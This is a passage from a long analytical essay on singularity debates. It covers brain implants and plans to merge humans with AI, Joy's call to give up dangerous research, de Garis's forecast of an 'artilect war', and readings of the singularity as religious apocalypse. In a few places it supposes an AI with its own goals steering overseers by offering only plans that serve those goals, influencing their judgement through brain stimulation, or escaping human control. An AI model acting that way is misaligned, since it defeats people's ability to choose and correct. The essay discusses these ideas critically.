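Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the difference matters. A device's *interface capacity* is the amount of neural activity it can record. Only part of this is *decodable information*, from which a computer can work out something about the person. A still smaller part is the message that the person selects, recognises and confirms as their own. A word can be active in the brain's language areas because someone has just read it or has decided not to say it. A device that sent every such word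 would be faster, but the person would no longer control what it transmitted.

The last of these rates may be low in everyone. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour conveys only about ten. In Jiang's example of typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. Other researchers dispute the figure of ten. It also comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so it cannot rule out a faster stream of thought inside. But Musk's fourth step depends on such a stream, which nobody has measured.

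### Who has an implant

Very few people have received a brain implant. In October 2026, Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* reported about a hundred people in clinical trials worldwide. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* shows that the count varies widely with the definition used. One review found 67 people in long-term trials up to 2023, and a broader one found 214 patients.

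Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company had more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin what it called the country's first pivotal trial of a brain implant of this kind. A pivotal trial is the large study a company relies on when it asks for permission to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that the implant is still experimental.

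All of Neuralink's trials are for people who are paralysed or have lost their speech because of ALS, a spinal injury or a stroke. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, eight years after a lake accident paralysed him from the neck down. In *The Merge*, an article for LIFE magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how Arbaugh had depended on a stick in his mouth to use a screen. He can now move a cursor by thinking. According to Neuralink, people without a disability typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, several of its participants have reached this range, and one exceeded it in his first week.

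These results are good evidence that implants can restore abilities, but no trial has tested whether they can give healthy people new ones. A surgeon can justify opening the skull of someone who cannot move or speak, but would find it much harder to justify for someone who can already use a keyboard.

### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to avoid the surgery. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives two figures for the company's first funding round, $252 million according to Bloomberg and $250 million according to TechCrunch. The investors included OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* notes that the round reportedly valued Merge Labs at about $850 million.

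OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, a post from January 2026, describes Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs plans to reach much higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI, and OpenAI will develop scientific AI models with it. The post says Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". It does not mention conflict between species or the danger of becoming a bootloader.

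The company is still at an early research stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, and has not said publicly which products it plans to offer. Several of its founders previously worked on ultrasound at a non-profit laboratory, whose team used it to detect signals connected with hearing in people with brain injuries. Ultrasound can measure blood flow in the brain, which follows the activity of neurons. But blood flow changes over seconds, while neurons fire within thousandths of a second, so blood flow alone is a poor basis for a faster channel.

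Altman leads a company that is trying to build superintelligence, and he helped found another that may sell people a connection to it. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. If AI threatens to outpace people, both companies may profit from the threat, and neither has shown that connecting people to AI would reduce it.

### Who would be in charge

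The time people need to think would limit Vinge's composite minds even if the interface were perfect. Suppose someone needs ten seconds to judge each proposal from an AI and five seconds to answer by voice. An instant interface would raise the rate from four decisions a minute to six. If the AI produced one proposal every second, it would have to wait for the person or carry out nine out of ten proposals without approval, and each improvement in the AI would make this problem worse.

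A Neuralink prototype shows how a person and an AI might divide work. According to an article in Tesla Mag, Neuralink engineers spent three days at the home of a man who had lost his speech and built a function that he starts by thinking "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task. An AI agent called Grok then carries out the task on his computer by itself. Neuralink presents this as a first example of what a faster link between brain and machine could do. But the link carries only a short request, which anyone with a microphone can already give an AI agent by voice, and the agent makes all the decisions about how to fulfil it.

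Control may not require speed, though. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans, so even at ten bits per second a person could make that choice in one second. The head of a large organisation directs thousands of people with a few decisions a day. That person needs to understand the plans and to know that others will carry out the chosen one honestly. An AI with its own goals could present 1,024 plans that all served those goals, and a faster channel would only let the person approve one of them sooner.

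Nick Bostrom had similar doubts in *Superintelligence*. He noted that brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Bostrom thought the real limit was how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives. He also doubted that people could load knowledge directly into their heads, because each brain stores ideas in its own pattern of connections rather than in a shared format.

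Jiang also argues that if a device copied a pianist's brain activity into someone else, the pattern would have to fit that person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might still speed up learning. Faster learning could be valuable to people and still fall far short of matching an AI that copies its skills to a new computer in minutes.

Sending signals into the brain also creates a new danger, because an AI that could stimulate someone's brain might influence the judgements that were supposed to keep it under control. Altman already found it hard to resist algorithms that could influence him only through a screen.

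### Chalmers's four outcomes

David Chalmers asked in his 2010 paper what place humans could have in a world with superintelligence. He listed four possibilities:

- **Extinction.** No humans remain.
- **Isolation.** Humans live apart from the superior minds and have little contact with them.
- **Inferiority.** Humans live among the superior minds as lesser beings.
- **Integration.** Humans become superintelligent themselves.

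Merging with machines is meant to achieve integration. Chalmers thought that people could enhance their brains for a while, but would probably have to give up the biological brain entirely to match the speed of machines in the long run. The figures above support his view. A faster connection to an unchanged brain would make life among superior minds more convenient, but people would still be inferior to them.

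Supporters of merger therefore face a choice that already arose with Vinge's composite minds. The human part stays slow if the merger is modest, but the more radical the merger is, the less clear it is that anyone has survived.

Timing is also a problem for merger as a defence. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the full merger in 2045. If Good's intelligence explosion happened in between, people would meet superintelligence with the brains they have now. Kurzweil's smooth curves leave time to adapt, but his dates do not rule out an earlier explosion. The merger has to come before the danger to protect anyone, but AI already outperforms people in many kinds of work, while brain interfaces do not yet match human speech.

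### Would a merged human survive?

Torres objects to the radical version of the merger, arguing that uploaded minds would have no bodies, never age and, as Vinge also expected, blur into one another. Such "digital posthumans" would belong to a new species, so a successful merger would cause the disappearance of humanity that it was supposed to prevent. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the same objection to the future that Altman calls the good case.

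This is a strong objection to uploading everyone, but Torres applies it to much more. They treat students' use of chatbots to write essays as a small step towards digital posthumans. Depending on AI may well damage people's ability to think, but it doesn't make them any less human. Torres also claims that Altman himself expects most people to be enslaved and then eliminated, and that Altman considers this the best case. Altman makes no such forecast in his essay. His best case is the merger, and he wants to avoid humanity fading away.

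Transhumanists reply that a person can change without dying. An adult has a different body, beliefs and memories from the child they used to be, but nobody thinks the child has died. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always changing. They argue that if doctors replaced a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same work, there would be no moment at which that person died.

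This reply works much better for slow changes that keep someone's memories and character than for copying. If a computer scanned a brain and left it unharmed, there would be two minds with the same memories, and the person in the original body would gain nothing from the other's survival. They would be no better off if the scan destroyed the original brain. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains at death so that others can upload them later. That would be copying after a long interruption, so the comparison with growing up does not help.

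Even gradual change preserves individuals better than it preserves the biological species, which would still disappear if everyone became an upload. Transhumanists usually answer that the change should be voluntary and that people who do not want it can stay as they are. The defensive argument undermines this answer because, if people must merge to survive, as Kurzweil's warning implies, those who do not want to merge must either do so anyway or face a world in which they may have no place.

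Torres also objects that only the rich would be able to merge. They argue that powerful people who already live behind gates and build bunkers would never allow everyone to join them. So far, participants in medical trials have not needed to be rich, because doctors choose them for medical reasons, and Vance notes that Arbaugh's family was not well off. But this is little evidence of who could later buy an enhancement. Kurzweil usually answers that new technology is expensive only while it works badly, as with mobile phones.

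That may be true of chips, but surgery does not become cheaper in the same way. Even at ten million brain operations a year, surgeons would need more than eight centuries to operate on everyone now alive. An implant could therefore protect at most a minority by 2045, even if billionaires paid for the operations. A cheap headset could reach billions of people, but nobody has yet built one that reads the brain as well as implanted electrodes do.

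## Bill Joy's call to stop and Hugo de Garis's forecast of war

Some people who believed Ray Kurzweil's forecasts did not welcome them. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and left with part of his next book, which forecast that people would gain near-immortality by becoming one with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that people should give up some of the research leading to that future. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, agreed with much of the forecast but wanted the machines built. He expected the disagreement over whether to build them to end in a war that would kill billions.

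### What Joy took from Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil's book quoted a passage about two futures in which machines do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually nobody can run society without the machines, and switching them off would amount to suicide. This future could come about without hostile machines or an intelligence explosion. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Joy discovered on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

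Joy found a similar argument in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Taxes on the robots' output could support people, perhaps for a long while, but he expected robots to replace humanity eventually.

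The prospect of merging with machines did not reassure Joy either. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy thought it far more likely that a person "downloaded" into a machine would no longer be human in any sense we understand.

### Why self-replication worried him most

Joy was concerned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny robot might copy itself. If the number of copies doubled daily, one would become about a billion in thirty days.

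Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large installations. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Companies were also developing them for profit, so they would spread widely. A small group could then cause a catastrophe, perhaps by accident. His most extreme example was "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that destroys all life.

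This argument fits germs much better than robots. A virus gets everything it needs to copy itself from its victims, whereas a self-copying robot would need chips, motors and factories. AI falls in between, because a finished program is easy to copy but producing the leading ones takes very expensive computers. For now, Joy's claim that the new dangers need no large facilities is wrong about the most advanced AI. This makes his remedy easier to apply to AI than to germs, because inspectors can find a giant data centre more easily than a flask.

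### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy considered two other remedies. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. A defensive shield, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that Eric Drexler had proposed, might attack the living world it was meant to protect. That left *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015), by the science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer, calls the essay an "antitechnology manifesto". But Joy thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and he went on working on software.

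Joy modeled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. Relinquishment would require inspections of laboratories and computer networks, new protection for companies' secrets, and scientists willing to report violations despite serious personal consequences.

Critics of Joy's proposal replied that nobody could enforce it. Joy had already conceded that it would be hard to enforce, because the new technologies have both commercial and military uses and inspection on the necessary scale would reduce privacy and freedom. Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. He accepted narrower bans, for example on machines that can replicate in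 the natural environment.

A ban can still be useful if some groups ignore it. Suppose that 100 groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year. The yearly risk is then nearly 10 percent, and a ban that stops 90 of the groups cuts it to about 1 percent. Kurzweil objects that the remaining ten may be the most reckless. That is a good reason to combine a ban with research on defences, but the ban fails completely only if those ten groups cause nearly all of the risk.

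The other main reply is that relinquishment gives up enormous benefits, as Joy also acknowledged, which might include cures for most diseases. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. If a technology could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it for a year would benefit people now alive only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk is at least 30 percent. If it is 30 percent, a one-year delay would be justified by removing about a fortieth of the danger, but a 42-year delay would allow as many deaths as removing all of the danger would prevent. The lost benefits are therefore a much better objection to a permanent ban than to a pause. If future generations count too, however, even a very long ban could be worthwhile.

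### De Garis's godlike machines

De Garis had been writing about this subject since 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he forecast that brain-like computers would lead to the main global political issue of the next century. *The Artilect War* (2001), an earlier version of his 2005 book on the conflict he predicted, defines an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", as a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

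A later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, gives the calculation. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of 10^16 bits per second. A handheld object that stored one bit on every atom, and switched each atom as fast as physics seems to allow, would process about 10^40 bits per second. The ratio of 10^24, or a trillion trillion, compares only switching speeds, and de Garis admits that the machine would also need the right design to be intelligent. He expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, but ordinary memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit. His political argument doesn't depend on these figures, because it requires only that machines be clearly superior to people.

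De Garis expects humanity to split into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. They see this as humanity's destiny and accept the risk that the artilects will exterminate people.
- **Terrans** want to stop them, because the only way to reduce that risk to zero is never to build artilects.
- **Cyborgists**, as Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

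De Garis calls himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He thought never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", but he wrote the book so that people could stop the Cosmists if they chose to. He continued his own research because he believed dangerous machines were still decades away.

### The road to war

The 2001 version describes these steps:

1. Household robots improve every year, and their owners begin to wonder how intelligent they will become.
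2. Terran groups sabotage companies and assassinate their leaders.
3. A machine does something terrible, such as poisoning its owners.
4. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries resist because their economies depend on the industry, but eventually nearly all governments become Terran.
5. Cosmists continue in secret. Several hundred of them settle on an asteroid, disguised as miners, and develop weapons as well as artilects.
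6. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the two sides go to war.

In the conference paper, which has no ban or asteroid, the Terrans take over a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgists before the machines become too powerful. The Cosmists have been expecting this and strike back. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the published book to the premise of a summer blockbuster. De Garis had helped to found a film company because he thought a film would reach more people than the book.

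### Why hybrids leave no neutral ground

Some people told de Garis that humans could avoid this conflict by becoming artilects themselves. He replied that this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, because otherwise unmodified people would see modified ones as machines in disguise.

De Garis imagines a mother who has a grain of nanotechnological material added to her newborn's brain. By his estimate, the grain has trillions of times the brain's computing capacity, so the child would use only about a trillionth of its mind for human thoughts. He writes that the mother has "killed" her baby because it is now an alien with a human face. Terrans would also become more paranoid because they could not recognise such people at a distance. In the conference paper, the growing number of cyborgs brings the Terrans' first strike closer.

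De Garis calculates that adding even a cubic millimetre of the material would turn a person into an artilect, so in his view nobody could be only slightly modified. Today's brain implants only restore lost abilities, and there is little reason to regard their users as a rival species. A long series of small changes like these would produce the people between human and artilect that he rules out.

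Hillis and de Garis therefore draw opposite conclusions from gradual change. Hillis is more likely to be right if the changes are cheap and the advantages modest. De Garis's fear becomes more reasonable if a few people quickly gain great power and hide how they did it. He is also partly right about disguise, because purges against hidden enemies tend to spread to anyone under suspicion. This shows that hybrids could make a purge worse once it had started, but not that they would start one.

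### Where the billions come from

De Garis calls a death toll in the billions "gigadeath". He reaches this estimate by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late twenty-first century. The graph gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The table shows how many people would die in a war in 2090 if deaths kept growing at the average exponential rate between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. The second row uses 5 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, which is closer to most historians' estimates.

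| Deaths in the Napoleonic Wars | Forecast if the Second World War killed 50 million | Forecast if it killed 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 billion | 17 billion |
| 5 million | 0.7 billion | 2.9 billion |

One of these results is twice the present population of the Earth, and changing a single number reduces the forecasts by more than 80 percent. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people around 1860, and the eight decades since 1945 without another war on the scale of the world wars. He is also inconsistent about political deaths in the twentieth century, which the conference paper puts at about 300 million and *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* puts at about 200 million.

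A large nuclear war could already kill billions, so a figure that large is not absurd. But the graph shows only how deadly such a war might be, not how likely it is.

### Would fear lead to war or to laws?

De Garis thought a major war "almost certain". His forecast requires five steps: machines become superior, opinion divides bitterly, laws fail, armed groups form on both sides, and their fighting kills billions. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of such a war would be about one in three.

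De Garis's war also requires AI to develop slowly enough for people to form parties and armies, but too quickly for governments to control it. He admits that if machines improved themselves explosively, they could escape human control within seconds and the debate would become irrelevant. He expected slower progress because he thought engineers would have to understand the brain piece by piece, but they have since built very capable AI without doing so.

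De Garis's evidence for a bitter division is that audiences at his lectures split roughly evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects. He had expected 90 percent to be Terrans. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and a show of hands doesn't show that they would fight over the question. De Garis also expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger seemed real. In the 2001 version, nearly the whole world would then be fighting a few hundred people, who could kill billions only if they had a secret weapon that no government could match.

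Fear leads to regulation in that version too, and war follows only because the ban fails. De Garis says it would fail because some countries would refuse to join and individuals might build artilects in their basements. Joy had the same worry about small groups. The basement argument is weak today for the most advanced AI, which needs enormous data centres, although methods that need less computing power could change that. The problem of countries refusing to join is as serious as it was when Vinge argued that competition would defeat any ban.

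De Garis compares the dispute he predicts with the one between capitalism and communism over who should own capital. The comparison partly weakens his forecast of war, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the all-out war that both had prepared for, though the conflict killed millions of people in places such as Korea and Vietnam.

De Garis's idea of a closing window for a first strike is more convincing when applied to governments. A country that expects a rival's AI to give the rival permanent dominance has a reason to attack while it still can, even if half of humanity does not hate the other half. It could bomb data centres and kill relatively few people, but the war could grow if nuclear powers were involved. The kind of inspections Joy wanted would reduce the danger, because each side could check that the other was holding back.

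### Hughes and Torres on violence

The sociologist James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, also expected the danger of violence to grow. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, points to people who had already attacked scientists. Kaczynski sent 16 bombs, which killed 3 people and maimed 23. In 2011, anarchist groups that cited him claimed responsibility for shooting an executive in Italy and for attempted bombings of nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. Their list of targets included Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, although the institute was worried about dangerous AI.

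These attacks support the step of sabotage and assassination in de Garis's forecast, but they are tiny compared with a world war. Hughes was also puzzled that so few people who expected AI to destroy humanity did more than donate a little money. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near people who shared their views. A simpler explanation is that most of them thought murder was wrong and would not help.

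Hughes also describes bioethicists who feared a conflict between ordinary and enhanced humans. George Annas warned that posthumans might enslave ordinary people or slaughter them first, and Nicholas Agar warned that they might sacrifice ordinary people's interests to their own. Both wanted laws against such enhancement, which suggests that even this fear can lead to regulation.

The possibility of war came up again in October 2026, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The essay criticises plans to build superintelligence and then hand over power to it. Torres argues that supporters of these plans have not thought about how the handover would happen when nearly everyone opposes it. Torres presents the essay as a hypothesis about what might happen, and says they personally support only debate and persuasion.

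Torres claims that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over, but cites no survey. If Torres is even roughly right, de Garis's even split is wrong, and the conflict would be between the public and a small group with great wealth and technical power. In democracies, a majority that large could win by voting, provided governments could still control the companies. Violence would be more likely if people concluded that voting no longer made a difference.

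A preprint from August 2026 gives some support to the idea that conflict could begin before the machines arrive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many AI scenarios wrongly leave out organised opposition, and that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause social upheaval. He compares this to a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. De Garis's two sides would be in a similar position, since each would treat the other's preparations as proof of its intentions. But Jedlička stresses that opposition can also slow or redirect a technology, so the same fears could prevent the war.

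Today's arguments show some signs of de Garis's camps. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition" for a biological bootloader, meaning humanity. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Torres quotes, found this terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The newsletter *Countdown to Gigadeath* applies de Garis's forecast to the AI race between the United States and China.

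Many people fit neither camp in these quarrels between writers and public figures. Jedlička describes the views of leading AI experts as ranging widely, from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. In an open letter that Torres discusses, Scott Alexander rejects a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, but he wants scientists to have the time and resources to make it safe first. Like de Garis, he shares the Cosmists' goal and much of the Terrans' caution.

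## Robert Geraci's claim that the singularity is a religious apocalypse in technical form

Ray Kurzweil has called the effort to build intelligent machines a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, thinks readers should take such remarks at face value. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, argued that popular books about robots and AI combine scientific research with the apocalyptic thought of early Judaism and Christianity. He uses the term "Apocalyptic AI", also the title of his 2010 book, for the belief that machines will soon far surpass human intelligence, and that people will upload their minds into machines and live for ever.

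Geraci's main evidence is a comparison of two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil with the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish apocalypses such as 4 Ezra, which dates from the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. For the 2010 book, Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. According to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he has been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. Moravec told Geraci by email that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

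### The four features

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four features of Apocalyptic AI. The table matches them with the ancient beliefs that Geraci describes.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
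| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades |
| An imminent new world | God will soon defeat evil and found a perfect kingdom | Technology will soon create a paradise of computation that spreads through the universe |
| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Minds move into machines and live for ever as software |

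In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) cites Moravec's view that the worst aspect of a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". He also cites Kurzweil, who writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine" and expects the universe's "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Both men expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. Moravec also describes an Eden in which robots do the work and people enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" before they upload themselves. Geraci compares this to the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth, which comes before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem.

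Geraci also finds the same certainty about the end in ancient and modern writers. The ancient writers thought it was part of God's plan, while Moravec and Kurzweil think evolution and technical progress make it inevitable.

Geraci's comparison is weaker on dualism. Revelation describes a war between good and evil powers, but a body that wears out is not evil. Contempt for the body owes at least as much to Plato as to Paul, who promised believers a better body rather than an escape from having one. Moravec's future also has no moral judgement. He writes that an entity that "fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten", and its moral conduct would make no difference.

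The thesis also fits uploading much better than it fits composite minds. Geraci acknowledges that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and become cyborgs by adding computers to their brains.

### Where the resemblance comes from

Geraci argues that these beliefs both resemble Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas and result from them, because those ideas pervade Western culture, even though nearly all the writers who hold them reject the God of those religions. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals when a factory introduced them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. In Geraci's account, Japanese people more readily welcome robots into daily life, and few dream of leaving their bodies to join them.

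This is reasonable evidence that religion affects how people receive a technology, but weaker evidence about where Moravec got his ideas, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Geraci himself notes that Moravec drew on science fiction, including Arthur C. Clarke's, and first published his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1978.

James Hughes, the sociologist who worried about violence over transhumanism, points out that Gilgamesh sought immortality in one of the oldest surviving stories, and that a Buddhist text promises a kingdom without war whose people live for 80,000 years. If people in many cultures hope for long life in a perfect world, an American engineer could arrive at the same hope without inheriting it from the Book of Revelation. The two-stage ending is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for Geraci's claim than the wish to live for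 ever.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a contributor to the 2019 symposium, objected that Geraci's account leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson call this a "powerful remonstrance".

### What Geraci concludes about truth

In 2010 Geraci wrote that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect what the public expects and what governments and investors fund. He wanted people to debate the religious claims openly, alongside the technical ones.

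Geraci later went further in *Engineering Prophecies*, writing that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he grants that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to measurable progress, which is at least more promising than a vision in the night. His other objections, which don't concern religion, are that exponential growth cannot last, resources are limited, and charts leave out unexpected events.

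Writing around 2018, Geraci thought the future Moravec had predicted was little closer than in the 1980s. His example of current progress was Kurzweil's team at Google, which was working on suggested replies to emails. His judgement now looks wrong about machine intelligence but right about mind uploading, which nobody has come close to doing.

### Where the catastrophe comes

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defines *millennialism* as the expectation that this world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. He includes secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism, and argues that hopes and fears about technology follow the older religious types. Those types differ mainly in when they expect the catastrophe. Premillennial Christians expect disasters before Christ returns to begin the good age, while postmillennial Christians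 expect human effort to bring about the good age gradually before he returns. Stories of pure doom have no good age after the catastrophe.

Kurzweil mostly describes gradual progress, as postmillennial Christians did. His curves rise smoothly, and no disaster has to happen before people can merge with machines. But postmillennial Christians thought they had to work for the good age, whereas Kurzweil says his trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions.

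The merger proposals of Elon Musk and Sam Altman are closer to the premillennial type, in that they predict danger and suggest that people who transform themselves may survive it. Hughes thinks most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky ones who merge, and he compares this to *Left Behind*, a series of Christian novels about the people who remain on Earth after believers have gone to heaven. Altman and Musk, however, present merger as a plan that might fail, and neither describes superhuman AI as a trial that purifies people or rewards them for their faith.

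Most warnings of extinction are conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects people to die if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, so he wants them not to build it. He also thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could bring enormous benefits, so his forecast can be doom or paradise depending on what people do. Religious prophets can issue conditional warnings too, as Jonah did to Nineveh, so people who warn of doom need not think the end is fixed.

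Hughes wanted to make such thinking more careful without getting rid of it. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the four errors he warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Moravec makes the first error when he argues that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. But buyers may be unable to detect such software, and some will want it for attacking other people.

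UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports a 2026 survey in which people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused these attitudes, but it does show that people with apocalyptic beliefs can respond to danger in opposite ways.

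Hughes saw exclusive messianism in Yudkowsky's institute, which at the time hoped to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. He called this "magical thinking", and it was a lot to expect of a small group. Yudkowsky has since abandoned that plan and now wants governments to stop everyone, including his own allies, from building superintelligence.

### From comparison to insult

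Many evangelical Christians believe in the *Rapture*, when Christ will suddenly take living believers up to heaven. By 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* was calling the singularity "the Rapture for geeks", as First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008) reported with approval. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the better-known version of the phrase.

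In 2011, the day before a widely publicised date for the Second Coming, the religious magazine *First Things* ran a point-by-point comparison, *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*. Among its points are that both events are expected to happen at a specific moment, and that belief in both depends on faith, which the New Testament defines as "the evidence of things not seen". By these criteria, almost every forecast would be religious, because an eclipse also happens at a specific moment and nobody has seen any future event.

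Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, makes a better criticism in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, an interview with Gilman (2026). He finds it silly that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". Gilman adds an idea from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that communists and fascists were trying to bring the final verdict of history into the present world. He applies it both to AI's promoters and to those who warn against it, because both believe that a small group of initiates is overseeing the end of history. This describes the self-importance of some company leaders well, but it is a much poorer description of people who want voters and governments to make the decisions.

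The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil at a "Singularity Summit" in 2008 and treated the subject as a joke. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, says that it now scares him because ChatGPT caught him by surprise and because billionaires who believe in some version of the singularity have become close to President Trump, who has cut regulation of AI. Both are reasons to take the subject seriously whether or not the believers form a cult. Horgan doesn't show that they do, since his evidence is mostly that they want to live for ever and treat technology as others treat God.

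Horgan's scientific objection is that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. He overlooks drugs that turn the immune system against tumours, which doctors began using widely after 2011 and which led to a Nobel Prize. Slow progress in medicine is still a fair reply to Kurzweil's claim that everything is accelerating, but it has little bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research.

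In a November 2026 essay, Kahn reads several technologists as religious visionaries. When Musk predicted that money won't matter in 2036, Kahn first considered this as an economic forecast, then decided it was a vision of the end times and a sales pitch. Musk sells cars, rockets and AI, so he benefits if customers stop worrying about their savings, much as a preacher benefits if the congregation expects the millennium and gives generously. That is a good reason to distrust Musk's word. But Kahn dismisses the forecast by saying there is no particular reason to believe it, without examining what would happen to prices and wages if machines could do nearly all work.

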